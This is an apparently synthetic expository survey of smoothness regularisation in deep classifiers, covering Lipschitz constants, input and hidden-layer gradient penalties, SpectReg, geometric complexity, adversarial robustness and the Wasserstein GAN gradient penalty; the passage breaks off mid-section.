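# Input-space and latent-space smoothness in deep classifiers: the evidence from mixup and gradient penalties

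## What it means for a classifier to be smooth, and in which space

An image classifier is a function that takes a picture and returns a label. In a deep classifier, this function is a neural network, a chain of simpler functions called layers. The picture enters as a list of pixel values. The first layer multiplies this list by a matrix of adjustable numbers, called weights, and applies a simple nonlinear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. Each later inner layer does the same to the previous layer's output, using its own weights. The list of numbers an inner layer outputs is a hidden representation of the picture, and the space of all such lists is a latent space. The last layer outputs one score per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one, and the classifier returns the class with the highest probability.

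Training adjusts the network's weights, usually by some form of gradient descent, to lower a loss on a collection of labelled pictures. The loss is large when the network gives the right label a low probability. A big network can bring this loss close to zero on the training pictures and still mislabel new ones. This failure is overfitting, and the usual measure of it is the generalisation gap, training accuracy minus test accuracy. A regulariser is anything that researchers add to training in the hope of narrowing the gap. Two old ones are weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero, and dropout, which switches off random hidden units at each training step.

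Research on smoothness in classifiers leans on a few public image collections.

| Dataset | Pictures | Size in pixels | Classes | Training images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | handwritten digits, greyscale | 28 × 28 | 10 | 60,000 |
| CIFAR-10 | colour photographs | 32 × 32 | 10 | 50,000 |
| CIFAR-100 | colour photographs | 32 × 32 | 100 | 50,000 |
| TinyImageNet | colour photographs | 64 × 64 | 200 | about 100,000 |
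| ImageNet (2012) | colour photographs | varies, often cropped to 224 × 224 | 1,000 | about 1.28 million |

The number of examples per class matters as much as the total, because regularisers tend to help most when examples are scarce. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*). CIFAR-100 has 500, and so does TinyImageNet (Galilai Group, *Tiny ImageNet*).

### Measuring smoothness

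Training data alone cannot determine what a network does on a new image. *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning* (2026) proves that, for any network and any test point outside the training set, one can add a term that is zero, with zero slope, at every training point but nonzero at the test point, with a height that depends on the weights. The original and altered networks then train identically, with the same loss at every step, but their outputs at the test point move by different amounts. Preferring one network over the other requires an assumption about how the function behaves between the data points, usually that its output changes slowly.

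The standard way to state this is the Lipschitz inequality. A function f satisfies it with constant K if, for every pair of points u and v,

‖f(u) − f(v)‖ ≤ K · ‖u − v‖.

The Lipschitz constant of f is the smallest K for which ‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ K‖x − y‖ holds for all pairs of inputs x and y. It is the largest ratio of output change to input change. Measuring these changes requires choosing a metric, a rule that assigns distances, for the outputs and for the inputs. Rosca, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *A case for new neural network smoothness constraints*, prefer the Lipschitz inequality to other notions of smoothness partly because it leaves the choice of metrics open.

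A function's Lipschitz constant depends heavily on how the distance between inputs is measured. Consider a function that adds up the 3,072 values of a CIFAR image (32 × 32 pixels in three colours). Its Lipschitz constant is √3072, about 55, under the ordinary Euclidean distance; 3,072 under the distance that counts only the largest change to any single value; and 1 under the distance that sums the absolute changes. The scale of the inputs also matters. Rosca (2023), in *On discretisation drift and smoothness regularisation in neural network training*, limited a small network's Lipschitz constant to 1 on two moons, a toy dataset of two interleaved crescents, and got a poor fit. Rescaling the same points, with the limit still at 1, gave a much better fit.

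The Jacobian J(x) is the matrix of derivatives of every output with respect to every input at the point x. A small change δ to the input changes the output by approximately J(x)δ. The spectral norm of J(x) is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector, and this is the local Lipschitz constant in Euclidean distance. Training penalties often use the Frobenius norm instead, which is the square root of the sum of all squared entries, because it is easier to estimate and never smaller than the spectral norm. For a function with a single output on a convex domain, the global Lipschitz constant equals the largest gradient norm anywhere in that domain (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026, *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*). A penalty that acts only at the training points therefore lowers the slope at those points but does not bound the steepest slope elsewhere.

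### What the input gradient leaves out

Because a classifier is a chain of layers, the chain rule gives its Jacobian as a product:

J(x) = J_L · … · J_2 · J_1,

where each factor is the Jacobian of one layer, taken at the hidden representation that x produces there. Any penalty on the input gradient depends on this product and on nothing else. The individual factors can be large or small as long as they multiply to the same matrix.

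Suppose the first layer multiplies one coordinate by 10 and another by 0.1, and the second layer does the reverse. Each layer has a Lipschitz constant of 10, so multiplying the constants gives an upper bound of 100. But together the layers return every input unchanged, so their combined constant is 1. Two layers reach the product bound only if the first maps the direction it stretches most onto the direction the second stretches most, which is why *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* (2025) adds correction terms for the alignment between consecutive layers.

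In large networks, the Lipschitz bound can be far from the network's actual behavior. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) trained a language model of 145 million parameters with a norm limit on its weight matrices. Composing the Lipschitz constants of its components gave an upper bound of 10^264 for the whole network. Yet its largest activation on a batch of 393,000 tokens was 160, compared with 148,480 in a network without the limits, so it was operating far from the worst case that the bound describes.

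It is also possible to smooth the whole network while constraining its individual layers very little. When Rosca penalised the input gradient on the two moons data, the function became smoother around the data, but the penalty constrained the individual layers only weakly.

### The objection of 2017 and the reply

In *Gradient Regularization Improves Accuracy of Discriminative Models*, Varga, Csiszárik and Zombori (2017) trained image classifiers with a penalty on the derivative of the loss, or of a random combination of the logits, with respect to the input pixels. They reported higher accuracy, especially with few training images. In their introduction, they objected that their method deals with the metric of the input space, while images are sorted into classes in "the latent spaces emerging during training".

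The three researchers replied that other recent techniques had the same limitation and were succeeding anyway, which in their view weakened the objection significantly. Their examples were mixup, which trains a classifier on weighted averages of pairs of images and their labels, and the gradient penalty of the Wasserstein GAN, an image generator trained with a second network that scores real images against generated ones. Both techniques dated from 2017, so the track record was short. The researchers also called overcoming the limitation a promising direction and planned to try penalties on gradients with respect to hidden activations.

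The objection can mean two things. One is that pixel distance is the wrong distance, so limiting change per unit of it limits the wrong quantity. The other is that large sensitivities inside the network can cancel in the product of Jacobians, so the penalty misses them. A better metric on images would address the first problem but not the second.

### Pixel distance as the wrong distance

Moving a handwritten 7 three pixels to the left changes many pixel values, but it is still a 7. Adding one short stroke can turn a 1 into a 7, and the pixel distance between those two images is much smaller. Requiring a classifier's output to change slowly with pixel distance therefore limits the difference between its outputs for the 1 and the 7 much more than the difference between its outputs for the two 7s.

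Saini, Adsumilli and Bovik (2026), in *JLD*, measured the mismatch between pixel error and human judgement on TID2013, a collection of distorted photographs that people have scored for quality. Among pairs with equal pixel error, the pixel measure matched people's preference 51.1% of the time, which is about chance. A distance computed from the activations of a pretrained vision network matched it 79.9% of the time. In one photograph, heavy JPEG compression and heavy colour noise produced almost the same pixel error, but people scored them 1.66 and 4.47 respectively, where higher is better. These scores measure quality, though, and badly compressing a photograph of a parrot does not change its class. The result shows that pixel distance is a poor model of human vision, but not that a classifier trained with a pixel-based penalty learns worse than it otherwise could.

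Rosca and colleagues make the general argument. The right amount of smoothness depends on which changes ought to leave the output alone, and only the data and the task can settle that. A constant function is perfectly smooth and useless. A network can also be too smooth in the wrong metric, and ignore changes that do alter the class. Their proposal is to impose the inequality after a learned map h:

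‖f(h(x)) − f(h(y))‖ ≤ ‖h(x) − h(y)‖.

The map has to keep whatever information the task needs, and it has to be learned, because nobody can write one by hand for every task. The paper suggests that in a good feature space, pictures of cats lie near pictures of dogs. It presents an argument with small demonstrations on two moons, MNIST and CIFAR-10, and none of its experiments shows smoothness under a learned metric beating smoothness under pixel distance.

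Moving to a latent space may not automatically be an improvement, because the Euclidean norm on a hidden representation is one choice of metric among many and can be a mediocre one. Saini and colleagues found that plain Euclidean distance between early activations, with all 384 directions weighted equally, had a correlation of 0.784 with human scores. Output activations did worse, at 0.742. Weighting the early directions by how strongly the network's output responds to each raised their correlation to 0.850.

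A second difficulty with measuring smoothness in latent space is that the scale of a hidden representation is arbitrary. Multiplying the representation by 10 and dividing the next layer's weights by 10 leaves the classifier's output and input gradient unchanged, but shrinks the gradient with respect to the representation to a tenth of its size. Pixel values have a fixed scale that the network cannot change.

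### Sensitivity that cancels inside the network

The other reading needs no claim about images at all, and a network with one input shows it. Let

h₁ = x, h₂ = 0.9x, f = 10·h₁ − 10·h₂.

Then f = 10x − 9x = x. The slope of the output with respect to the input is 1, so a penalty on the input gradient is small. But the gradient with respect to the hidden pair (h₁, h₂) is (10, −10), which has norm √200, about 14.1.

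The output is most sensitive when h₁ rises while h₂ falls, but no change in x moves them that way. As x varies, (h₁, h₂) stays on the line h₂ = 0.9·h₁, along which the output changes by only 0.74 per unit of distance. The hidden gradient, whose norm is 14.1, is almost perpendicular to this line. A hidden-layer gradient penalty would push the network towards a smoother one, such as f = 0.55·h₁ + 0.50·h₂, which has a hidden gradient norm of 0.74 and computes the same function of x up to rounding. The extra smoothness therefore doesn't improve predictions in this toy example.

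A latent-space penalty becomes useful when the hidden activations leave the line they followed during training. Suppose engineers connect a new input feature u to the second unit, so that h₂ = 0.9x + u. The output becomes x − 10u, so u = 0.1 lowers it by 1. An input-space penalty would have penalized this slope if u had been present during training, but it was not.

Shifted data can have the same effect if the network is nonlinear. Suppose h₂ equals 0.9x up to x = 1, where the training data stop, and stays at 0.9 beyond. The output still has a slope of 1 at every training point. Past x = 1 the slope is 10, so at x = 2 the output is 11 instead of the 2 that extrapolating from the training data would give. Something similar happens in input space. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (2023) reports that when two-layer ReLU networks are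 trained on data confined to a low-dimensional subspace, the gradient perpendicular to that subspace stays large, and it is larger when the data occupy fewer dimensions. An input gradient penalty can act on those directions because it differentiates with respect to every pixel, but it cannot act on a hidden direction if no pixel change moves the activations along it.

The remaining case is a change to the weights. If rounding turns the 0.9 into 0.91, the output drops from x to 0.9x, so an error of 0.01 in one weight becomes a 10% error in the result. In the gentler network, the same rounding changes the output by about half a percent. Newhouse and colleagues state the general rule that a network's sensitivity to the weights of its first half depends on how sensitive the second half is to its input.

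The opposite can also happen, where the early layers stretch a direction that the final layer ignores, so the logit doesn't show the hidden layer's sensitivity. Panahi, Nazerian and Pezeshki (2026), in *Dynamics to decision*, give an example in which the logit depends on only one of two hidden units. At one point away from the decision boundary, the hidden representation moves by 2.04 per unit of input, and the part that affects the logit moves by 0.42. A small change to the final layer's weights could make the logit sensitive to the rest of that movement.

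They also trained a small network on two moons and compared how much its hidden representation stretched at each test point with how much it stretched at the nearest point on the decision boundary. In 924 of 4,813 cases, it stretched more at the test point, where the class does not change. After fine-tuning with a penalty on this excess stretching, the count fell to 6 and accuracy barely changed.

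Larger networks show a similar surplus of movement in directions that affect the output less. Saini and colleagues examined a pretrained vision network and picked out the 64 of 384 early directions to which the output responds most. Across 120 distortions of one photograph, those directions accounted for 9.6% of the squared movement of the activations, compared with 16.7% if the movement were spread evenly.

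### What would count as evidence for the reply

Varga and colleagues inferred from the success of mixup and the GAN penalty that the objection is weak. That success shows that input-space methods are useful, but not that hidden-space methods would do no better, which is what the objection is about. Testing this requires applying the same idea at the input and at a hidden layer, with the same architecture, data and tuning effort. If the hidden-layer version performs better, the objection holds, however well the input version did against a plain baseline.

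The outcome being measured must also be one that could differ between the networks. In the one-input toy, the network with the hidden gradient of 14.1 and the gentle one have identical test accuracy by construction. Real networks come close to this. Rosca and colleagues trained two MNIST classifiers with different learning rates and found the same test accuracy but different smoothness, as estimated from the product of the layers' norms. In *Provably Reliable Classifier Guidance via Cross-Entropy Control* (2026), two MNIST classifiers of similar accuracy had very different input gradients, and the smoother one was better at steering an image generator towards the right digit. Equal accuracy on ordinary test images is therefore weak evidence about cancellation. Better tests are performance on shifted data, performance with noisy weights, and calibration (whether the classifier's confidence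 matches how often it is right).

The reply also assumes that its two examples work through smoothness in pixel space. Mixup changes the labels along with the training images, so some of its benefit may have little to do with pixel distance. The Wasserstein GAN gradient penalty is applied to a network that doesn't classify images, and good generated images are weak evidence about a classifier's accuracy.

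## Input gradient penalties on classifiers

The kind of penalty that Varga and colleagues defended goes back to 1991, when Harris Drucker and Yann LeCun proposed double backpropagation. Ordinary training sends an image forward through the network to get the loss, then works backward through the layers to find how the loss changes with each weight. Continuing the backward pass to the pixels also gives ∂L/∂x, the vector of derivatives of the loss with respect to each pixel value. Drucker and LeCun added the squared length of this vector to the loss. Gradient descent then requires the derivative of this term with respect to each weight, which takes a second backward pass through the calculations of the first.

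In 1991 the two researchers worked out these derivatives by hand, and slow hardware limited them to networks with two hidden layers. By 2017 software could compute the derivatives automatically, and Varga and colleagues needed only a few lines of code to apply the penalty to a residual network, a deep network in which each block of layers adds its output to its own input. Other researchers had rediscovered the penalty in the meantime, mostly as a defence against adversarial examples, images altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels them. Varga and colleagues took the idea from the Wasserstein GAN and wanted to know whether it makes a classifier more accurate on ordinary images.

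TangentProp, which Patrice Simard and colleagues also proposed in 1991, penalises derivatives only in chosen directions, such as the change in pixel values when a picture rotates slightly. This avoids part of the problem with pixel distance, because it smooths the function only along directions that should not change the class. But a researcher has to list those directions in advance. Varga and colleagues worked with penalties that treat every direction alike.

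### Which derivative to penalise

Varga and colleagues compared four main penalties on a classifier with m classes. Here z denotes the logits, p the probabilities, y the label (a vector with 1 for the right class and 0 for the others) and J the Jacobian of the logits with respect to the pixels.

| Penalty | Term added to the loss | Gradients needed per image |
|---|---|---|
| Loss gradient (double backpropagation, also called DataGrad) | ‖∂L/∂x‖² | 1 |
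| Jacobian of the probabilities (JacReg) | squared Frobenius norm of ∂p/∂x | m |
| Jacobian of the logits (FrobReg) | squared Frobenius norm of J | m |
| Random projection of the logit Jacobian (SpectReg) | ‖Jᵀr‖² for a random vector r | 1 |

The first penalty is a disguised version of the third. The usual loss for classifiers is the cross-entropy, L = −Σ yₖ log pₖ. Substituting the softmax formula for pₖ, and using the fact that the entries of y add up to one, gives

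L = −Σ yₖzₖ + log Σ exp(zⱼ).

The derivative of this with respect to the logit zₖ is pₖ − yₖ. The chain rule then gives

∂L/∂x = Jᵀ(p − y).

The gradient of the loss with respect to the input is a sum of the logit gradients, each weighted by the network's error on that class, p − y, where p is the predicted probability and y is the label. As the network fits an image, p approaches y and the penalty, the squared norm of this gradient, goes to zero even if J, the Jacobian of the logits, stays large. With two classes and a fixed J, raising the probability of the right class from 0.5 to 0.99 makes the penalty 2,500 times smaller.

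This fading makes the penalty hard to tune. If the weight is too small, the penalty vanishes before it has any effect, and if it is too large, the network cannot fit the data. In one series of MNIST runs, accuracy rose with the weight and then collapsed beyond about 20, but the best weight in the paper's comparisons with other regularisers was 50. SpectReg's best weights in those comparisons were 0.05 or less, and it worked over a wide range of weights.

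The Jacobian of the probabilities also shrinks as the network becomes confident, even when its prediction is wrong. It equals (diag(p) − ppᵀ)J, where J is the Jacobian of the logits, and the matrix in front of J approaches zero as one probability approaches 1. A penalty on J itself has no such factor, so it keeps acting until training ends. In a one-layer classifier, J is the weight matrix, and this penalty is ordinary weight decay.

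### One random vector instead of the whole Jacobian

Computing J exactly takes one backward pass per class, or 1,000 on ImageNet, while SpectReg needs only one in total. It multiplies each logit by a separate random number, adds up the results, and differentiates the sum with respect to the pixels. This gives Jᵀr, where r is the vector of random numbers.

With two classes whose logits have gradients a and b, Jᵀr is r₁a + r₂b, and its squared length is

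r₁²‖a‖² + r₂²‖b‖² + 2r₁r₂(a·b).

If r₁ and r₂ are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, then r₁² and r₂² average 1 and r₁r₂ averages 0, so the whole expression averages ‖a‖² + ‖b‖², the squared Frobenius norm of J. The cross terms also average 0 for any number of classes. SpectReg also divides r by √m, which only rescales the penalty.

An estimate from a single random vector can be far off. Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida (2019), in *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization*, proved that with ten classes the standard deviation of one estimate is at most about 1.2 times the quantity being estimated. Averaging over a batch of 100 images should cut this to roughly 0.12 times. On MNIST, training with one random vector per image gave nearly the same accuracy and the same Jacobian norm as training with the exact penalty. Training this way took about 1.3 times as long as unpenalised training for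 a small network and about twice as long for a larger one on CIFAR-10.

Varga and colleagues also found no loss of accuracy from using the shortcut, SpectReg. With 2,000 MNIST training images, SpectReg reached 97.79%, the exact logit penalty 97.76% and the probability penalty 97.63%. Only the difference between SpectReg and the probability penalty was statistically significant.

### The accuracy gains of 2017

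Most of the experiments used deliberately small training sets. For each setting, Varga and colleagues drew 2,000 training images (200 per class), trained a network, tested it on 10,000 images, and repeated this ten times with a new draw. They tuned the learning rate, weight decay and other hyperparameters for the unpenalised baseline, then searched a grid for the best penalty weight. They used a small convolutional network with about 62,000 weights for MNIST and a residual network with about 2.5 million for CIFAR-10.

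| Dataset | Training images | Baseline | SpectReg | Loss gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2,000 | 97.39% | 97.79% | 97.89% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2,000 | 55.63% | 59.24% | 57.45% |
| CIFAR-10 with augmentation | 50,000 | 93.71% | 93.74% | 94.14% |

The 3.6-point gain on CIFAR-10 with 2,000 images is large compared with the variation between runs, which had a standard deviation of about 2 points for the baseline and 1.5 for SpectReg.

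It is less clear that the gain comes from smoothness in pixel space. The same CIFAR-10 experiment included a confidence penalty, which discourages the network from putting nearly all its probability on one class and does not use input gradients. It reached 58.30% accuracy, which gave about three quarters of SpectReg's gain, and the remaining 0.94-point difference could be chance. But on MNIST, combining the confidence penalty with the loss-gradient penalty gave 98.07%, better than either alone (97.57% and 97.89%), so the two penalties do not have exactly the same effect.

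The gains also shrink with more training data. The last row of the table shows results from the full CIFAR-10 training set, with random flips and small shifts of the images. Each figure is the best test accuracy among seven penalty weights, with one run per weight, which overstates the gains from both penalties. SpectReg beat the baseline at only one of the seven weights, by 0.03 points. The loss-gradient penalty beat it at six, by at most 0.43 points (43 of 10,000 test images).

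In *Matrix-Free Two-to-Infinity and One-to-Two Norms Estimation*, Tsyganov, Frolov and colleagues (2025) trained a wide residual network on the full CIFAR-100 dataset three times per setting. The baseline reached 75.5% accuracy, and penalties on the Frobenius, spectral and infinity norms of the logit Jacobian reached between 75.7% and 75.8%, with run-to-run variation of 0.2 to 0.5 points. They report better accuracy and robustness from penalizing a different norm, which measures the largest effect of any single pixel value on the logits. So the way a penalty combines the sensitivities of individual pixels can matter even when its metric on images stays Euclidean.

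### Flat at the training points and steep in between

A penalty that acts only at the training points may not make the function smoother. The network could be flat in a tiny neighbourhood of each training image and jump in between, like a staircase with one image on each step, and the penalty would still be close to zero. Varga and colleagues considered this objection more fundamental than the one about pixel distance, and they answered it with an experiment.

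One experiment with SpectReg fitted a ReLU network, with five layers of 64 units each, to 100 noisy samples of the curve sin(5x) for x between −1 and 1. Without a penalty, the mean squared error against the true curve, measured at 900 points, was 16.6 × 10⁻⁵. With SpectReg at its best weight, 0.03, the error fell to 1.6 × 10⁻⁵, and the fitted curve was smoother everywhere, including between the samples. Weights from 0.003 to 0.1 all reduced the error. A weight of 0.001 raised it to 24.5 × 10⁻⁵, and a weight of 0.3 raised it to 74.9 × 10⁻⁵ because it flattened the fitted curve.

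To check that the network could fit the staircase, they added a copy of each sample, shifted by 0.001, with the same target value. The network fit these pairs, so they concluded that training, rather than a lack of capacity, keeps networks from learning the staircase.

This one-dimensional test carries over to images only in part. Its samples lie about 0.02 apart on average, so a staircase would have to fit around a hundred steep sections into narrow gaps, and nearly every test point has a training sample close by on both sides. CIFAR-10's training images leave almost all of its 3,072-dimensional pixel space empty, so a function could be flat around every training image and steep over most of the rest without fitting its steep sections into narrow gaps. The sine experiment shows that gradient descent avoids the staircase where one is hard to build, but a staircase would be much easier to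 build in image space.

There is a plausible reason why gradient descent does not flatten the network only in a tiny region around each training image. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its slope is constant within each piece. Each unit has a bias, an adjustable number that sets where the unit switches on, and the biases help determine where the borders between pieces lie. Varga and colleagues point out that a tiny change to a bias leaves the slope at a training point unchanged, so a penalty on the logit Jacobian gives the biases no gradient. The penalty can flatten the piece that contains a training image, but its gradient does not push the network to shrink that piece. The network is therefore also flatter at any test image on the same piece.

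Measurements on real networks show a mild form of the staircase even without a penalty. In *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018) trained a network on MNIST and moved the input along a closed curve through three training digits. The Jacobian norm dropped sharply near each digit and rose between them, with a larger rise between digits of different classes than between digits of the same class. It stayed uniform along random curves far from any digit. This pattern doesn't hurt ordinary test accuracy if test images also lie in the flat regions, but it means that a low slope at the data is weak evidence about the slope elsewhere.

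Theory has not ruled out a network that is flat at the training images and steep between them. Wu and Li (2024), in *Adversarially robust generalization theory via Jacobian regularization for deep neural networks*, bounded how much larger the squared Jacobian norm can be on new images than on training images. Their bound grows with √(P/n), where P is the number of weights and n the number of training images. They trained a network with about 109,000 weights on 1,000 MNIST images, which makes the bound more than 150 times the training value, too loose to exclude such a network. The penalty still worked in practice, raising test accuracy from 89.5% to 93.6% as the squared norm fell from 1,280 to 3.1.

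*Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) gives a different kind of theoretical support. It proves, under certain assumptions, that training with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates the weights on small random batches, limits the function's curvature with respect to the input. Curvature here means how quickly the slope changes as the input changes. A staircase function that is flat at an image and steep right beside it has high curvature there, so SGD should discourage it.

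### Do smaller Jacobians mean better generalisation?

If flatter functions generalise better, networks with small Jacobians should have small generalisation gaps even when trained without a gradient penalty. Novak and colleagues tested this on thousands of fully connected networks that differed in depth, width, optimiser, learning rate and batch size, and that fitted their training images almost perfectly. On all the image datasets they tried, the average norm of the probability Jacobian at test images correlated positively with the generalisation gap. Training on random labels or using full-batch instead of mini-batch training raised both, while data augmentation lowered them. *Generalization Comparison of Deep Neural Networks via Output Sensitivity* (2020) reports a similar link for convolutional networks, where the output's sensitivity predicted the test loss even before training.

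Part of the link between the Jacobian norm and generalisation may reflect confidence. Novak and colleagues found that the probability Jacobian predicted test performance better than the logit Jacobian. The probability Jacobian includes the softmax factor, which shrinks as the network grows more confident. Some misclassified images had Jacobian norms many orders of magnitude smaller than those of correctly classified images, as one would expect if the network was confident in its mistakes. In the MNIST experiments of Varga and colleagues, however, penalising the probability Jacobian worked less well than penalising the logit Jacobian.

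A correlation across networks also doesn't show that lowering the norm will raise accuracy. Hoffman and colleagues lowered it directly on CIFAR-10 with all 50,000 training images:

| Regulariser | Test accuracy | Norm of the logit Jacobian |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 115.1 |
| Weight decay | 77.8% | 29.4 |
| Dropout | 80.7% | 184.2 |
| Jacobian penalty | 75.4% | 4.0 |

The penalty made the Jacobian almost thirty times smaller and lowered accuracy by 1.4 points. Dropout gave the highest accuracy and the largest Jacobian. The comparison puts the penalty at somewhat of a disadvantage, since Hoffman and colleagues reused the penalty weight from MNIST without tuning it. With 30 images per class, the same weight raised accuracy from 26.6% to 30.0%, which agrees with Varga and colleagues' finding that the benefit is greatest when data are scarce.

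Smoothness might matter more on shifted data than on ordinary test images. Networks trained on MNIST were also tested on USPS, a different collection of handwritten digits. The Jacobian penalty raised accuracy from 80.4% to 81.3%. Weight decay raised it to 83.3% and dropout to 81.9%, although both reduced the Jacobian norm less than the penalty did. Combining all three gave 85.7%.

### Geometric complexity

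In *Why neural networks find simple solutions*, Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2022) studied the penalised quantity as a measure of complexity, which they called geometric complexity. It is the average, over the training images, of the squared Frobenius norm of the network's logit Jacobian. SpectReg estimates this quantity up to a constant factor. Geometric complexity is zero for a constant function and equals the sum of the squared weights for a linear function.

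Dherin and colleagues found that many common training choices lower geometric complexity without an explicit penalty. In their experiments, it fell with stronger weight decay, a larger learning rate, smaller batches and noisier labels. They also trained residual networks of increasing width on CIFAR-10. As the networks grew wider, test loss and geometric complexity both fell, rose and fell again.

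A logit's slope with respect to the weights is linked to its slope with respect to the pixels through the first layer. Let δ be the derivative of the logit with respect to the output of the first layer's matrix multiplication. The logit's derivative is δxᵀ with respect to the first layer's weight matrix W₁, and W₁ᵀδ with respect to the image x. SGD favours solutions where small changes to the weights have little effect. This keeps δ small, so the slope in pixel space is also small unless W₁ is large. Dherin and colleagues prove a general inequality of this kind that covers all layers.

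This may help explain why explicit penalties had so little benefit on full datasets. A well-tuned baseline with weight decay, small batches and a high learning rate already has low geometric complexity, which leaves less for a penalty to reduce. When Dherin and colleagues penalised geometric complexity directly, test accuracy increased on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. But to study each effect separately, their main experiments used plain SGD without momentum, augmentation or a learning-rate schedule, which leaves more room for improvement than a tuned baseline does.

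Like the penalty, geometric complexity misses steep regions that contain no training data, as Dherin and colleagues note.

### Penalties as a defence against adversarial images

Input gradient penalties have a more direct use in defending against adversarial images. Suppose an attacker may change each pixel value by at most ε. To a first approximation, this can raise the loss by at most ε times the sum of the absolute values in ∂L/∂x. Penalising that sum is a substitute for adversarial training that needs less computation. In adversarial training, each step searches for a damaging change to the image and then trains the network on the altered image.

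For years, input gradient penalties performed poorly on large datasets. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024) showed in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* that much of the problem was the activation function. They trained ImageNet classifiers with the penalty, including Swin-B, a vision transformer with smooth activations, and ResNet-50, a convolutional network that normally uses ReLU. They tested the classifiers with AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, allowing changes of up to 4/255 of the pixel range.

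| Network and training | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Swin-B, ordinary training | 84.19% | 0.00% |
| Swin-B, gradient penalty | 77.78% | 51.58% |
| Swin-B, adversarial training | 77.20% | 56.12% |
| ResNet-50 with ReLU, gradient penalty | 16.94% | 6.82% |
| ResNet-50 with GeLU, gradient penalty | 60.34% | 30.00% |
| ResNet-50 with ReLU, adversarial training | 59.46% | 31.60% |
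| ResNet-50 with GeLU, adversarial training | 59.34% | 32.64% |

Replacing ReLU with GeLU, a smoothed version of it, raised the penalised ResNet's accuracy under attack by 23 points and the adversarially trained one's by 1. Gradient descent on the penalty depends on how the network's slope changes with the weights. A ReLU unit's slope jumps between 0 and 1, and the gradient carries no information about the jumps. Varga and colleagues noticed this discontinuity in 2017 and saw no harm from it. This may be because their penalty was weaker. They chose penalty weights that maximised ordinary accuracy, whereas the ImageNet penalty is strong enough to lower a Swin-B's ordinary accuracy by over six points.

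On Swin-B the penalty gets within five points of adversarial training in 63% of the computing time. A training step took 1.85 seconds, against 2.94 for adversarial training and 0.75 for ordinary training. The penalty's second backward pass also uses extra memory and can be numerically unstable. To avoid these problems, *Layer-wise Derivative Controlled Networks* (2026) proposes computing the derivatives during the forward pass and penalising the accumulated Jacobian from the input to each layer. This also penalises stretching in an early layer that a later layer undoes, which an ordinary input gradient penalty misses.

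Robustness results do little to settle the 2017 objection, however, because the attacker's budget is itself a pixel distance, so a penalty on change per unit of pixel distance should do well on these tests. A side experiment by Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues suggests that even on these tests, the amount of pixel sensitivity isn't all that matters. They trained a Swin-B to align the gradient of a class score with the edges in the image, without limiting the gradient's size. Accuracy under attack rose from 0% to 35.02%, and accuracy on clean images was 76.80%.

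## The Wasserstein GAN gradient penalty

One of the two examples Varga and colleagues gave in 2017 was the Wasserstein GAN gradient penalty, which is used to train image generators and limits how fast a network's output changes per unit of pixel distance. The penalty works well, but whether its success weakens their objection depends on why it works.

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, is a pair of networks that train against each other. The generator turns a list of random numbers into an image. The discriminator receives either a real image or a generated one and outputs a score for how real it looks. Training alternates between adjusting the discriminator to separate real images from generated ones and adjusting the generator so that its images score higher. The generator never receives a real image and learns only from the gradient of the discriminator's score with respect to the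 pixels of the images it produces.

A classifier can return the right label even if its input gradient is badly behaved. A GAN's generator, however, learns from the discriminator's input gradient, so a badly behaved gradient gives it useless directions. Training may then never settle, or the generator may produce only a few kinds of image, a failure called mode collapse.

### Why the critic needs a limited slope

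With a perfectly trained discriminator, training the generator on the original GAN loss minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the real and generated distributions, a measure of how much they differ. This divergence is at its maximum whenever the distributions do not overlap. Suppose an "image" is a single number, with all real images at 0 and all generated images at 5. Moving the generated images closer, to 1, leaves the divergence at its maximum, so the generator's loss does not improve.

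The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance by which one would have to move the generated points to turn them into the real ones. In the example it falls from 5 to 1. A theorem called Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality gives another way to compute it:

W = max over f of [average of f on real images − average of f on generated images],

where f ranges over all functions with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. The Wasserstein GAN trains a network, called the critic, to play the part of f. In the example the best critic is f(x) = −x, which scores 0 on real images and −5 on generated ones, a difference of 5. Without the limit, f(x) = −1000x would give 5,000, and the difference would measure nothing. Pixel distance enters the method through this limit, which uses Euclidean distance between images.

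The first Wasserstein GAN enforced the limit by clipping every weight of the critic to a small range [−c, c]. This bounds the Lipschitz constant, but in *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs*, Gulrajani, Ahmed and colleagues (2017) found that clipped critics learned much simpler functions than the best critic on toy datasets, and that their weights clustered at the two ends of the allowed range. They also found that in a 12-layer critic, with c set to 0.1, 0.01 or 0.001, the gradient grew or shrank exponentially as it passed back through the layers.

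### A penalty that pulls slopes towards 1

Gulrajani and colleagues replaced clipping with a penalty on the critic's input gradient. For a critic D, real images x and generated images x̃, the critic's loss is

L = E[D(x̃)] − E[D(x)] + λ · E[(‖∇D(x̂)‖ − 1)²],

where E denotes an average and λ is 10 in all their experiments. Each x̂ is a random point on the straight line between a real image and a generated one, x̂ = εx + (1 − ε)x̃, with ε drawn uniformly between 0 and 1.

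The target of 1 comes from a property of the optimal critic. When the optimal transport plan pairs a generated image with a real one, this critic's score rises from the generated image to the real one by exactly the distance between them. Because its slope can never exceed 1, the slope must equal 1 all along the line between the two images, and the gradient must point straight at the real image. A slope of 1 is impossible to enforce everywhere, so Gulrajani and colleagues penalized deviations from it only on lines between real and generated images.

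But they drew the pairs at random, and the result about the slope holds only for pairs in the optimal transport plan, which are hard to find. Jolicoeur-Martineau and Mitliagkas (2019), in *Gradient Penalty from a Maximum Margin Perspective*, point out that the method therefore gives only a lower bound on the Wasserstein distance.

The penalties that Varga and colleagues applied to classifiers are smallest when the function is flat. This one is not, as the cost of different gradient norms shows:

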